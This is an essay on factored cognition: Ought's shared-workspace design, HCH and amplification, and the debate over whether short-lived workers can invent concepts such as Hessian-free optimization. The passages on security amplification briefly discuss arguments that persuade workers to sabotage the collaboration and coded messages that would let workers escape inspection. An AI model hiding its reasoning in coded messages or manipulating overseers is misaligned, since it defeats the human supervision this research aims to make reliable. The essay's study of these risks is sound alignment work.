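# Open-ended research and concept invention under factored cognition

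## What factored cognition is, and why open-ended research is a hard test for it

Factored cognition splits a thinking task into small, mostly self-contained pieces and gives each to a separate worker. A worker, which may be a person or a running copy of an AI model, sees only its own piece, spends a short time on it, returns a result and keeps no memory of the job. The non-profit Ought made the idea its main project in 2018. Its introductory page, *Factored Cognition*, describes the workers as "individual agents who don't know the big picture" and starts from a thought experiment. A person with a computer and fifteen minutes can answer many questions, but not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose she could hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each with fifteen minutes of its own, and those copies could call on further copies. Ought wanted to know what such an arrangement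 could and could not do.

Multiplication is an ideal case for factored cognition. Suppose a worker receives 347 × 26. She asks one colleague for 347 × 20 and another for 347 × 6, gets back 6,940 and 2,082, and adds them to make 9,022. The colleague with 347 × 6 can split it further into 300 × 6, 40 × 6 and 7 × 6. Whoever works out 40 × 6 doesn't need to know about the larger problem, and anyone can check that answer without seeing the rest.

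The factored cognition hypothesis, in the loose form that Ought was exploring in 2018, extends this to thinking in general: people can recursively break any cognitive task down into self-contained, interpretable pieces that one person can do in about ten minutes. The demanding requirement is that the pieces be self-contained. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem and doesn't know it concerns physics should be able to do a piece of it. On an ordinary team, by contrast, an engineer who designs the brakes for a car knows she is helping to build a car.

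Workers who follow written instructions and pass each other messages can carry out any computer program, though slowly. So if they fail at a problem, it is because they could not devise the right program by combining ten-minute efforts.

### Why the workers are short-lived

The case for a ten-minute limit comes from machine learning; for a group of people, the limit is mostly a nuisance. Training a model to imitate human thinking takes many recorded examples, and the only concrete way Ought knew to get them was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. (A worker's context is everything it can take in and hold while doing its piece.) A project can pay for a very large number of ten-minute samples, but nobody can collect a million examples of a year's research. The limit can't be too short either, because a worker with too little time spends all of it reading the instructions.

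The other reason is that a supervisor can read everything that passes between workers, because every piece of work begins and ends with a written message. A person who thinks about a problem for a year keeps most of her reasoning in her head. Inspection only helps if the messages mean what they appear to mean. Two workers who exchanged coded messages could get around any time limit.

One weakness of the data argument is that language models learn from text that people wrote after months or years of thought, so their training is not confined to ten-minute thinking. Whether that matters depends on what long thinking consists of. If a thousand days of thought repeats the same kinds of step as the first ten minutes, as in arithmetic, then a model that had learned the short steps could run for longer, and splitting the work would lose little. But if long thinking gives the thinker concepts and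 habits that she did not have on the first day, then ten-minute samples do not contain what matters, and a chain of ten-minute workers might not reproduce it. One would expect to see this difference in research.

### Amplification and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) builds a training method on this kind of delegation. A human expert H takes a question, asks several copies of a model X subquestions, and uses their answers to compose an answer to the original question. This step is called amplification, and the paper writes Amplifyᴴ(X) for the expert and the copies working together. X then learns to predict the whole group's answers, which improves each copy and therefore the next group, and the cycle repeats. The method is meant for work "beyond human scale", which no single person can do or judge. The paper's examples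 include advancing the scientific frontier.

Each round needs to produce only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from them, and the copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. But if the answers to subquestions stop helping at some level of difficulty, training stalls there, and the paper's experiments do not show where that level is. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-written algorithm split up the problems in place of a human. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They are optimistic because human organisations often outperform individuals. But factored workers lack the years together and the shared understanding of the project that members of a laboratory have.

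In 2016 Paul Christiano described HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idealised tree of consultations. Hugh has a machine that answers any question just as he would if he had the machine, so in effect he consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. The tree is useful only if each Hugh passes on something smaller than what he received. If he forwards his question unchanged, his copy does the same, and the forwarding never ends. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might think he could prove it from lemmas A, B and C, and send each lemma to a copy, who looks for further lemmas in turn. Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

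In a discussion of the idea, one person guessed that ten levels of people, each with one day and ten queries, could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, provided they could also pass short references to larger documents. Such a tree contains more than a billion person-days, or about three million years of work. The same person added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

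Versions of the scheme also differ in how much a worker may read. In the generous version, she has between fifteen minutes and a day, and can read as much as that time allows. In the strict version, she receives one message from a fixed list. Christiano has speculated that a list of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. A message from the smaller list carries about 27 bits, the same as two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a message from the larger list carries about 100 bits.

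The limit is this tight for security reasons. *Universality and security amplification* describes a clever argument that persuades a worker to sabotage the whole collaboration. Adding copies of the worker doesn't help, because the same argument would persuade every copy that read it. Very short messages leave little room for such an argument, but they leave equally little for a half-formed idea or an unexplained anomaly. A lookup table that lists a response to every possible input could replace a worker of this kind. The claim that such workers can do research is therefore a claim about a huge arrangement of lookup tables, and it is much stronger than the same claim about people who can read pages.

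### What open-ended research demands

In open-ended research, nobody knows the right question at the start, new concepts have to form along the way, and understanding builds up over months or years. Ought recognized in 2018 that problems are particularly challenging for factored cognition when people solve them only after learning concepts over an extended period, as with an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has picked up intuitions from solving many easier exercises. Workers with only fifteen minutes each would need an explicit, written substitute for those intuitions, and Ought was not sure what it would look like.

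Unlike a textbook exercise, which has a known answer and a chapter that leads up to it, a research problem doesn't come with a known way to split it. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* uses Fermat's last theorem as its example of a very long project, and claims that people can almost always decompose such projects into subtasks that don't need the full global context. A reader replied that, in mathematics at least, finding the right decomposition is often the hard part. He doubted that undergraduate-level reasoning at enormous speed would match fifty years of a mathematician's work.

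The history of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that the subquestions needed to solve a problem may not be known at the start. The problem dates from the seventeenth century, but Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet connected it to a conjecture about elliptic curves only in the 1980s, and Andrew Wiles knew what he had to prove only after that. A worker given the problem in 1900 could not have delegated the proof of that conjecture, because nobody had stated it yet. Defenders of factored cognition answer that workers can ask "what approach should we take to this problem?" before they split it. They can, but finding the right approach may be about as hard as solving the problem.

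Research sometimes requires reframing, which means replacing the question under study with a better one. For some two thousand years geometers tried to derive Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai instead worked out what geometry looks like if the postulate is false. If a tree of workers were given the older question, a worker near the bottom who was asked to prove a lemma might begin to suspect that the whole project was misconceived. But her job would be to return a proof or report failure. The worker above her would see only that reply, and would have little reason to take "no proof found" as evidence of a problem with the original question.

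Concept invention is harder to define. It means forming a new idea that lets people state or solve a problem in a way the earlier vocabulary did not readily allow. For example, Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then asked which equations can be solved that way, and found the answer in the group of permutations of an equation's solutions that preserve the relations among them. The word "readily" is needed because one can always restate a claim about groups in the older language of permutations, at great length. Newness is a matter of degree, and judges can disagree about it.

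Later steps in research can also depend on understanding gained in earlier ones. Johannes Kepler's model of Mars's orbit, based on a circle, missed some of Tycho Brahe's observations by about eight minutes of arc. Kepler rejected the model because he knew Tycho's measurements well enough to be sure that the error was not in them, and he went on to find the ellipse. A successor with only a note that the model fitted to within eight minutes might well have called it a success. A better note would have mentioned Tycho's accuracy, but its writer would have had to know that this fact mattered.

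A critic of HCH has built a toy model of this last demand, in which each answered subquestion raises a thinker's understanding of a problem by a fraction c of its present level, because people who understand more ask better questions. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. With c at 0.1, a worker with time for 20 questions multiplies her understanding by about 6.7. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question, but works through 100,000 of them, multiplies hers by about 22,000. These numbers are only illustrative. In this model, the disagreement is about whether each worker can take over her predecessor's understanding from a written record. If she can, a chain of short-lived workers gets the same compound growth as the lone thinker, but not if each has to start again from near the bottom.

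### Three questions to keep apart

Discussions of factored cognition often treat three questions as one: whether short-lived workers can do a piece of research at all, how much effort it takes them, and whether anyone can still follow and check the result.

Given unlimited workers, a group could find any proof by trying every possible string of symbols, so asking whether such a group can do open-ended research is only interesting if brute-force search doesn't count. One sceptic gave an 85% chance that Ought would not get newcomers to the material, working for at most thirty minutes each, to do something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook. A more sympathetic commentator agreed that a small number of people probably couldn't do this, and thought that Ought didn't expect them to, since its plans involved much larger trees with software doing part of the work. A small group's success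 would therefore be strong evidence for the hypothesis, but its failure would be little evidence that a large tree would fail.

How much inefficiency matters depends on how factored cognition is used. Amplification can tolerate a lot of waste because nobody runs the full tree; the model learns to imitate it one layer at a time. People who pay a crowd of workers can't tolerate as much, because they have to run the full tree. Efficiency also matters for safety, since developers will be tempted to build AI systems some other way if factored cognition yields weaker ones.

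Checking is often the easiest of the three. Take the claim that no linear operator T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent (an operator is nilpotent if some power of it is zero). The usual proof includes the step λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. A worker who knows school algebra can verify that line without knowing what an operator is, and other workers can check other lines. But verifying the line does not explain why anyone would think to look at λ, an eigenvalue of T. In 2019 Ought moved from experiments that split up a task to experiments that split up the evaluation of experts' work. In one, participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing only a single step and not the review, and they could tell some of the valid arguments from the invalid ones. This is modest evidence that checking can be split up, but we can infer little from it about discovery.

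Four facts about any attempt at research by short-lived workers bear on these questions. The first is how long each worker lasts, because this limits how much time is left after the worker has learned what earlier workers found. The second is what persists between workers, which might be a bare answer, a page of notes or a full record of abandoned attempts. The third is whether anyone understands the whole project. If one participant followed everything from start to finish, success may be due more to that person than to splitting up the work. The fourth is whether the workers produced a new concept or only applied concepts they had brought with them.

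## Ought's design for shared workspaces: pointers, persistence and edits

When a worker leaves after fifteen minutes, whatever she has learned is lost to later workers unless she wrote it down. Ought's 2018 design mostly specifies where she writes it and who sees it next. Its basic unit is the workspace, a shared page that workers read and write on. A workspace has a question at the top, a body for notes and subquestions, and a space for the answer.

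The design is meant to be scalable, which Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* defines as producing better solutions as people put in more hours of work or better machine learning. Ought turned this into a question about algorithms by assuming that its short-lived workers are all well motivated and have the same background knowledge. A worker can then be treated as a function from text to text, and the problem is to find an algorithm that combines many calls to that function. One of the tasks Ought had in mind was writing a natural language processing paper that substantially advances the state of the art. Ought didn't expect such an algorithm to reach arbitrarily high quality on every problem. If it did, learning would be unnecessary for any task, even those that take people years to learn.

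### From a chain to a tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the design up one feature at a time. The simplest way to use several workers is iteration, where each worker improves the previous one's partial answer and leaves notes for the next. The alternative is recursion, where workers delegate subquestions, as in HCH, and each subquestion gets its own workspace. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, which describes the system Ought considered most promising, uses recursion because recursion can imitate iteration more easily than the reverse.

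When the workers are real people, a worker who asks a subquestion has to wait for the answer. If her clock stops while she waits, she gets more than fifteen minutes to think. Ought preferred to replace her, so that one worker handles the page up to the first subquestion and another takes over when the answer comes back. This discards whatever the first worker had in mind, which Ought considered acceptable as long as she could leave notes. The loss is trivial in arithmetic but matters more in research, where people often ask a question because they have a hunch about what the answer would mean, and the worker who had the hunch is no longer there to read the answer.

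Each workspace also has a budget, and a worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of it to allot. She therefore has to divide the budget before anyone knows which subquestions will prove useful, although she gets back whatever a subquestion doesn't use.

### Pointers

A pointer is a short reference, such as #1, to a larger object. Without pointers, workers could not sort a list of a million items, because nobody could give the first worker the whole list. A worker who receives the question "What is #1 × #2?" can open #1 to see the number or pass it on unopened. A book can be represented as a chain of pointers, in which each page shows a sentence or two and a pointer to the rest.

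Pointers let workers do research on objects too large for anyone to read in one sitting, such as a dataset or a body of literature. They also save labour through caching, in which the software stores a worker's response and reuses it whenever the same page comes up again. If a worker chose her step without opening pointer #1, the software can reuse that step for any value of #1. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports that the engineer Derek Elkins relied heavily on this reuse in a prototype called Affable. After he worked by hand through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the software could evaluate every further expression on its own.

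But pointers save work only when the worker doesn't open them. Suppose a million measurements pass through the tree behind pointers, and a suspicious number end in 5 because someone in the laboratory was rounding. A worker who sorts them without opening them can do so correctly, but she won't discover the rounding.

Ought also considered pointers to workers. Someone could send a message to @1 and get back a reply and a pointer, @2, to the same worker as she was after answering. The sender could later ask either version a follow-up question. In research, this would let people ask a predecessor what she meant by an odd remark. But nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind, so in practice a different person would answer after reading the same workspace, and would know only what was on it. Ought left this feature out of its proposed system, partly because workers can't build up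 much in their heads in fifteen minutes anyway, which is also the reason to doubt that they can do research.

### Edits and persistence

If workers can only add to a page, it soon fills up with finished steps. Edits let them overwrite or delete text. A worker can reword a subquestion after seeing the answers to others, or delete a failed approach, so that the next worker has time to read the page.

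Edits also destroy information. Ought pointed out that one person working on a page throughout would have seen every earlier version, while a series of workers each see only the current one. It thought this might not matter, because the design could ask each worker for a single good change. It matters more in research, where people who don't know that an attempt failed, or why, are liable to repeat it. The workspace could store its edit history, the sequence of changes made to it, and give later workers a pointer to it, but they would then have to read it. If 200 workers have edited a page and each change takes ten seconds to skim, reading the history takes 33 minutes, which is more than two workers' whole turns. This is an example of catch-up cost, the part of a worker's time spent learning what earlier workers found. Somebody therefore has to summarise the history and guess which failures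 will matter later.

In a plain tree, a workspace normally closes when a worker submits a response, and if the response is wrong, the error passes to everything above it. Persistence addresses this by keeping every workspace open. A workspace might start with the answer "I don't know", and the software can show it to a new worker at any time and ask for a small improvement. When someone changes a response, the software copies the change to the parent workspace and marks the parent as stale, meaning it needs another look. When someone rewords a subquestion, the workspace below it also becomes stale.

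Persistence is the feature that comes closest to letting research build up over months. But only text accumulates, and a new worker has just a few minutes to understand it. Ought wanted to limit the visible size of each page, whether the page held plain text, an outline or a computational notebook. It guessed that free-form text would suit people best, although text is harder to automate than a list of commands. Free-form text leaves room for half-formed ideas, but a long argument will still not fit on one screen.

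Persistence also means that someone or something must choose which workspace to improve next, even though no worker sees more than one. Ought suggested that looping over all of them might be enough in theory. But a research group that gave every open question equal attention would waste most of its time, because much of the skill in research lies in deciding what to work on. Ought hoped eventually to have the system itself make this decision by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" In the meantime, Ought tried human managers, who found the job harder than expected, and then wrote an automatic scheduler.

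### What Ought put off

Ought planned to build the system in stages. It considered multiple workers and some form of pointers indispensable for any nontrivial task. It added edits and persistence because recursive question-answering had proved difficult without them, and caching because pointers made caching easy. It planned to add contact with the outside world next, then reflection.

Workers would interact with users and run experiments only indirectly. The software gives them a pointer to everything observed so far, and they decide what message to send or what action to take next. The result is added to the record behind the pointer, and the whole computation runs again. Persistence makes this practical, since only the workspaces that depend on the new observation become stale. Research needs such a loop because experiments produce surprises, but the loop can only pass on what someone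 wrote down.

Reflection is a command that returns a pointer to the entire tree of workspaces. Workers can use it to check how much of the budget each kind of operation has used, or whether branches are duplicating each other's work. Without it, each worker may act sensibly within her own workspace while the project as a whole goes wrong, and nobody is in a position to see it. With reflection, the group could spot such problems and change its plan of work.

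Ought noted that without reflection, large computations may start to break down at some size, but that analysing a computation also takes a computation of some size. If trees became unreliable beyond 1,000 workspaces and a useful analysis of one took 5,000, the analysis would break down before it could help. Ought called the two sizes an empirical matter. The size needed for analysis could be very large in research, where even experts who have followed a programme for years disagree about whether it has stalled or is about to succeed.

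Ought also postponed meta-execution, Paul Christiano's scheme in which workers delegate even the steps of reading a question and deciding what to do with it. Meta-execution would require a great deal of labour before it saved any, and the basic system would have to work well first.

### How a question gets replaced

In the early 1850s, most physicians in London blamed cholera on foul air. Suppose a root workspace from that time contains the question "How can London prevent the next cholera epidemic?" A worker adds the subquestion "What in the air causes cholera?" and leaves.

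The worker who receives the question has a pointer to the register of deaths, and asks which districts fared worst. The answer is that death rates were highest in low-lying districts near the Thames. (The statistician William Farr did find this, and took it as evidence for the theory of bad air.) Her successor responds with "something in the air near the river". Without persistence, work on the question would end there, and the people above would start planning how to remove the smell.

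Because the workspace persists, new workers keep arriving at the page. One of them asks whether neighbours who breathe the same air die at the same rate. In parts of south London, two water companies had pipes in the same streets. The physician John Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among one company's customers in 1854, and 37 among those of its rival, which drew its water from further up the river. The worker changes the response to "probably not the air; deaths follow the water company", and the root becomes stale. The next worker sees that this answer rejects the question's premise. She replaces the question with "How does cholera get into people?", and the pages below it become stale too.

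So the design lets workers replace a bad question, at least when it is a subquestion they have passed down. Ought doesn't describe workers rewording the question they were given. If the original request had been about air, the workers could only have objected in their response and hoped the person who asked would listen.

It is harder to explain why anyone would ask about neighbours with different water, since nothing on the page suggests it. Snow had argued since 1849 that cholera begins in the gut and that people therefore swallow whatever causes it. The register didn't record who supplied each house with water, so he had to go from door to door, and he probably wouldn't have done this without his idea about how cholera spread. Persistent workspaces would have kept that idea and spread its consequences through the tree, but a worker would have had to come up with it first.

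### The trial tasks and the first experiments

Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposed five kinds of problem for testing such a system. Each was meant to require all the abilities Ought thought essential, but emphasized one of them.

| Task | Sample question | Ability it tests most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about books | "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?" | Using a source too large for one worker |
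| Fact-checking | "Is it true that [proposition]?" | Reasoning in explicit steps where people usually rely on an overall impression |
| Early textbook exercises | "Show that there are no wffs of length 6." | Using concepts that no worker has time to learn |
| Cost-benefit analysis | "Which airbnb should I stay at?" | Dealing with an outside world that changes, here the person asking |
| Prioritising to-dos | "What should I work on next?" | Reasoning about how to think |

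The textbook exercise comes from formal logic, where a "wff" is a well-formed formula. Of the five examples, it is the closest to concept invention, although the book supplies the concepts. Fact-checking starts from a claim that someone else thought worth making. A question about a novel stays fixed while people work on it, though finding the relevant passages resembles a literature search. A traveller looking for a place to stay might decide halfway through that she would rather visit another city, which is reframing on a very small scale. Prioritising is somewhat like choosing a research direction, except that the candidates are already listed.

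Ought thought that a system that managed all five could probably solve much more complex tasks with a large enough budget, though it warned that new kinds of failure might appear at that scale. The inference seems reasonable for long tasks of a familiar form. It is weaker for open-ended research, because none of the five requires inventing a new concept, or months of work in which each result changes the next question.

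Ought's first group experiments were more modest than any of these. Late in 2018, it ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, a web application for trees of questions, with seven to ten participants in each. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Participants finished only a few questions, but Ought was confident they could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. It also thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the central difficulty of the problem.

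Two of the lessons Ought drew fit poorly with treating workers as interchangeable. It wanted a mostly stable group of participants, who could become skilled at splitting up questions and discuss strategy in a chat, so some of what persisted was in people's heads rather than on the pages. To save time, it also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles make sense in an experiment on a known problem, but in open-ended research nobody has the full background information, and it is hard to tell beforehand which subquestions will be least informative.

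### Retrieving a note and noticing a connection

A shared record helps a worker find something she already knows to look for, but it helps much less with noticing that two notes are related when nobody has asked whether they are.

Suppose a project has 10,000 notes and a worker can read ten of them in her turn. A top page with ten pointers leads to ten pages with ten pointers each, and so on. Since 10⁴ = 10,000, any note is four steps from the top page, and the index takes only 1,111 pages. The number of steps grows slowly as the project grows, so a million notes would need six steps.

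Suppose that an important discovery depends on someone seeing two particular notes side by side, and nobody knows which two. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. A worker who reads ten notes sees 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 of them. Showing every pair to someone therefore takes at least 49,995,000 / 45 workers, or about 1.1 million. At fifteen minutes each, they would need about 278,000 hours in total. If the discovery requires seeing three notes together, the minimum is about 1.4 billion workers.

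One person reading at the same speed would read all 10,000 notes in 250 hours. She would forget much of what she read and would not compare the pairs one by one, but each note could remind her of any earlier one she still remembered. The number of workers needed also depends heavily on how much each can read. If each worker could take in 1,000 notes at once instead of ten, about 100 workers could cover every pair.

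Summaries reduce the number of workers in the same way. If someone summarizes each note at a tenth of its length, a worker can read 100 summaries in her turn and see 4,950 pairs, so the minimum falls to 10,100 workers. If someone instead sorts the notes into 100 topics of 100 notes each, and workers compare notes only within a topic, 11,000 workers might be enough. But then no worker sees the 99% of pairs whose notes are in different topics.

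The information scientist Don Swanson found a real case of this in 1986. Medical papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers constrict, reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. Hardly anyone had read both, so Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. Indexing the papers under blood viscosity, rather than by disease and diet, would have brought them together. A good category can make a discovery much easier, but someone has to think of the category first.

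Summaries have a similar weakness. One writer on factored cognition has proposed that a good subproblem has a short solution that includes only the information the larger problem needs. "Is this bishop move any good?" has a short answer, whereas an hour's thought about the whole position gives a player insights that she can't easily write down. This test is useful when people know what the larger problem needs. In exploratory work they often don't, so a summary may leave out a detail that would have changed the question.

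### Could watchers do the noticing?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, has a related objection. He thinks of a person's understanding as a great many parallel processes, mostly idle, that become active when something relevant comes up. For example, a programmer may believe, not quite correctly, that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The belief does little harm, because she will remember the exception when she writes a file path. Similarly, someone who has been silent all through a meeting will speak up when a colleague proposes something she tried last week without success. A factored worker can't do this, because she has already submitted her report and stopped working by the time her knowledge becomes relevant. For this reason Byrnes described himself as cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition, though he thought it worth trying.

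Defenders can reply that a worker could store an instruction before she leaves, such as "if anyone proposes drying the samples in the oven, show them #17". The software would then call a new worker and give her the pointer, and nobody would have to stay longer than fifteen minutes.

Some early AI programs worked in much this way. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s, kept its hypotheses about an utterance in a shared database called a blackboard. Independent modules, called knowledge sources, monitored the blackboard and ran when relevant data appeared. One might propose a word based on some syllables, and another might revise it because it didn't fit the phrase. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues presented the program in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a general framework for getting independent processes to solve problems together, as well as a solution for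 speech. The idea spread to other programs, and Nii (1986) traced its history in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*.

Many watchers may have something to contribute at once, and the group's time is limited, so the system must decide which to run. *Focus of Attention in a Distributed-Logic Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1976) addressed this problem, which a network of workspaces would also face. If watchers interrupt too readily, workers will spend their fifteen minutes on interruptions, but if the threshold is too high, an important interruption may not get through.

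Giving each note a watcher who compares it with every new note would not reduce the number of comparisons. The 10,000th note would set off 9,999 of them, and the total over the life of the project would still be 49,995,000. Software could easily make that many rough comparisons, for instance by looking for shared terms. That might well have linked the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, since both discussed the viscosity of blood. But it would miss notes that share no terms, and the notes that a new concept will connect may share none until the concept exists.

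The alternative is to give each watcher a narrow condition, so it rarely triggers. This suited speech recognition, because the designers of Hearsay-II knew in advance that the evidence would be sounds, syllables, words and phrases. In research, the people who write the conditions have to guess what will be relevant. Someone who thought bad air caused cholera might have asked for an alert for every report of a stench, but would have had no reason to ask for one for every mention of a water company.

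## Could workers who live one day invent Hessian-free optimization?

A shared workspace can hold any amount of text, but a worker can use only what she has time to understand. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based a test case on this limit in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), after Christiano challenged him to name a task that amplification could never manage. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart agent who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy runs for at most one day, which is long enough for it to understand algebra. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on calculus.

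Yudkowsky ruled out in advance the answer that the copies could together run an AI program that did the inventing. They could do this, since workers who follow instructions can carry out any program. But then the program would deserve the credit, and the copies would understand no more of the work than a trained dog would.

### The method, and why he chose it

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss f(θ), which measures how badly the network performs. The gradient ∇f gives the slope in each direction, and the simplest method moves downhill by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from θ. This method is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in one direction than in another. For example, f(x, y) = x² + 50y² has gradient (2x, 100y). If the multiple is above 0.02, y overshoots 0 by more at every step, but if it is below 0.02, x shrinks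 by less than 4% per step.

Newton's method also uses the curvature. The Hessian H is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and the method solves Hd = −∇f for the step d. In the example, H has 2 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so d = (−x, −y), and one step reaches the minimum. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each.

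Hessian-free optimization avoids storing the table. A procedure known as conjugate gradients can solve the equation approximately, and all it needs from H is the product Hv for a series of vectors v. That product is roughly the change in the gradient after a small move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇f(θ + εv) − ∇f(θ)] / ε

Each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients, and a modest number of products is often enough for a good step. Numerical analysts had combined these ideas by the early 1980s, and James Martens got the method to work on deep neural networks in 2010.

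The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, also published his challenge, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky conceded there that the example was slightly obsolete, since nobody used the method any more. He had wanted an idea with no simple human metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no everyday picture that would let someone without a mathematical grasp of calculus understand Hessian-free optimization well enough to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a picture existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

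Someone who pictures a ball bouncing between the walls of a long, narrow valley can see why slope alone is a poor guide, which is part of the idea. But the workers would have to invent a way to find out what a huge table does to a vector without ever writing down the table, and picturing the valley doesn't suggest that this is possible.

### What worried Yudkowsky about the workers

When Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to describe such a system, Christiano talked about people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the global picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. Yudkowsky accepted that the room as a whole might understand Chinese, but the person inside still couldn't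 use Chinese to order the food she likes. Similarly, well-meaning workers can't ensure that people use a method for good if none of the workers understands it.

Yudkowsky's doubts were more about short lives and limited ability than about groups. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he wasn't sure people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

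Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment. He didn't propose using Hessian-free optimization itself as the test, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. But he thought people could do things that looked even harder to him, and he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely which tasks should fail. He thought much of their disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work.

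### Scientists who think for a week and scientists who think for ten minutes

Alex Zhu, who wrote an FAQ on Christiano's research agenda, continued this disagreement in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. His example was uploading a human mind to a computer and running it 10,000 times faster. Zhu argued that however people split up this problem, solving it takes the equivalent of at least a year of general reasoning by a competent scientist, who accumulates knowledge and draws new inferences from it. He didn't see how HCH could do this unless the people in it became human transistors, workers who carry out steps of a larger computation without understanding what it does. He compared them to ants in a colony, where the colony does the thinking. Since none of the workers would know how to make that thinking safe, they would have to either refuse the task or take a serious risk.

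Zhu asked how workers could decompose the task of emulating a year of brilliant thought. Christiano first objected to the wording, since workers would decompose the problem itself and needn't reproduce anyone's thinking about it. Zhu agreed and edited his comment.

Christiano then asked whether Zhu believed that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. He could imagine believing this about problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people have to manipulate intuitively, or about workers who receive fewer than 100 bits each. But he didn't understand how it could be true of uploading. Scientists can divide up the possible approaches, and for each approach they can divide up the constraints it must meet and the models they need to build. Someone building a model can hand out the competing hypotheses, and whoever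 tests a hypothesis can hand out the observations.

Zhu conceded that he would be surprised if the 100,000 scientists with a week each failed, and he found it plausible that large teams of this kind could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. He was more sceptical about replacing them with a trillion scientists who think for ten minutes each. He thought that, if everyone started with the same knowledge, ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they became human transistors. He said he hadn't thought carefully about the ten-minute threshold and might revise it, but he was more confident that two minutes would be too short for any number of workers.

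Zhu expects the short-lived scientists to fail even with ten million turns of ten minutes each. That is 100 million minutes, nearly 10,000 times the 10,080 minutes in a week. Zhu is claiming that there is a ceiling beyond which extra workers don't help, whereas enough extra workers could eventually make up for mere inefficiency. The ceiling applies only to work that the workers understand, since workers acting as transistors could still run any program that someone gave them.

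Christiano's comparison also allowed for a great deal of waste. His 100,000 weeks add up to about 1,900 years, compared with one year for the lone scientist. Even if Zhu is right that the group would succeed, this could still be a very inefficient way to do research.

### Catch-up cost

Zhu based his view of the problem on a story about alchemists from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. The alchemists can't get far in one lifetime, so each generation distils what it has learned for the next. This helps, but a student still has to spend part of her life learning what her predecessors knew before she can add to it. Zhu thought that the people in HCH faced the same constraint, and that it would be far tighter if each had 30 minutes instead of 30 years.

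In a simple model, a worker lives for time T and needs time s to catch up. The useful share of her life is (T − s)/T, or zero if s ≥ T. A group of N workers has N(T − s) of useful time in total when s < T, so adding workers can make up for a small useful share, but the total is zero for every N once s reaches T. The same formula applies to an AI model with a limited context, if T is the length of text it can take in and s is the length of the record it has to read.

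Zhu guessed that a scientist with a week might need a day or two to absorb the results of decades or centuries of reasoning elsewhere in the tree. If she needs two days, she has 71% of her week left. A ten-minute worker who needed the same two days would have to live 288 times as long to finish reading. If somebody could cut the material down to eight minutes of reading, the worker would have two minutes left. Ten million such workers would have about 38 years of useful time between them, split into two-minute pieces.

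In Yudkowsky's example, each copy needs the whole day to learn algebra, which comes before calculus. If each copy has to understand calculus before it can contribute, then s is larger than T and it doesn't matter how many copies there are.

Reading time also grows as a project advances. Suppose that workers take turns, that each reads a summary of everything found so far, and that every hour of new work adds r hours to the time it takes to read the summary. The first worker can use her whole lifespan, T. The second has (1 − r)T left after reading, the third has (1 − r)²T, and so on. The useful time of the whole chain is

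T + (1 − r)T + (1 − r)²T + … = T/r

and no number of workers can push it above that.

| Hours of work that add one hour of reading | Most useful time with ten-minute workers | Most useful time with workers who have a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 17 hours | 4,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 167 hours | 40,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours | 400,000 hours |

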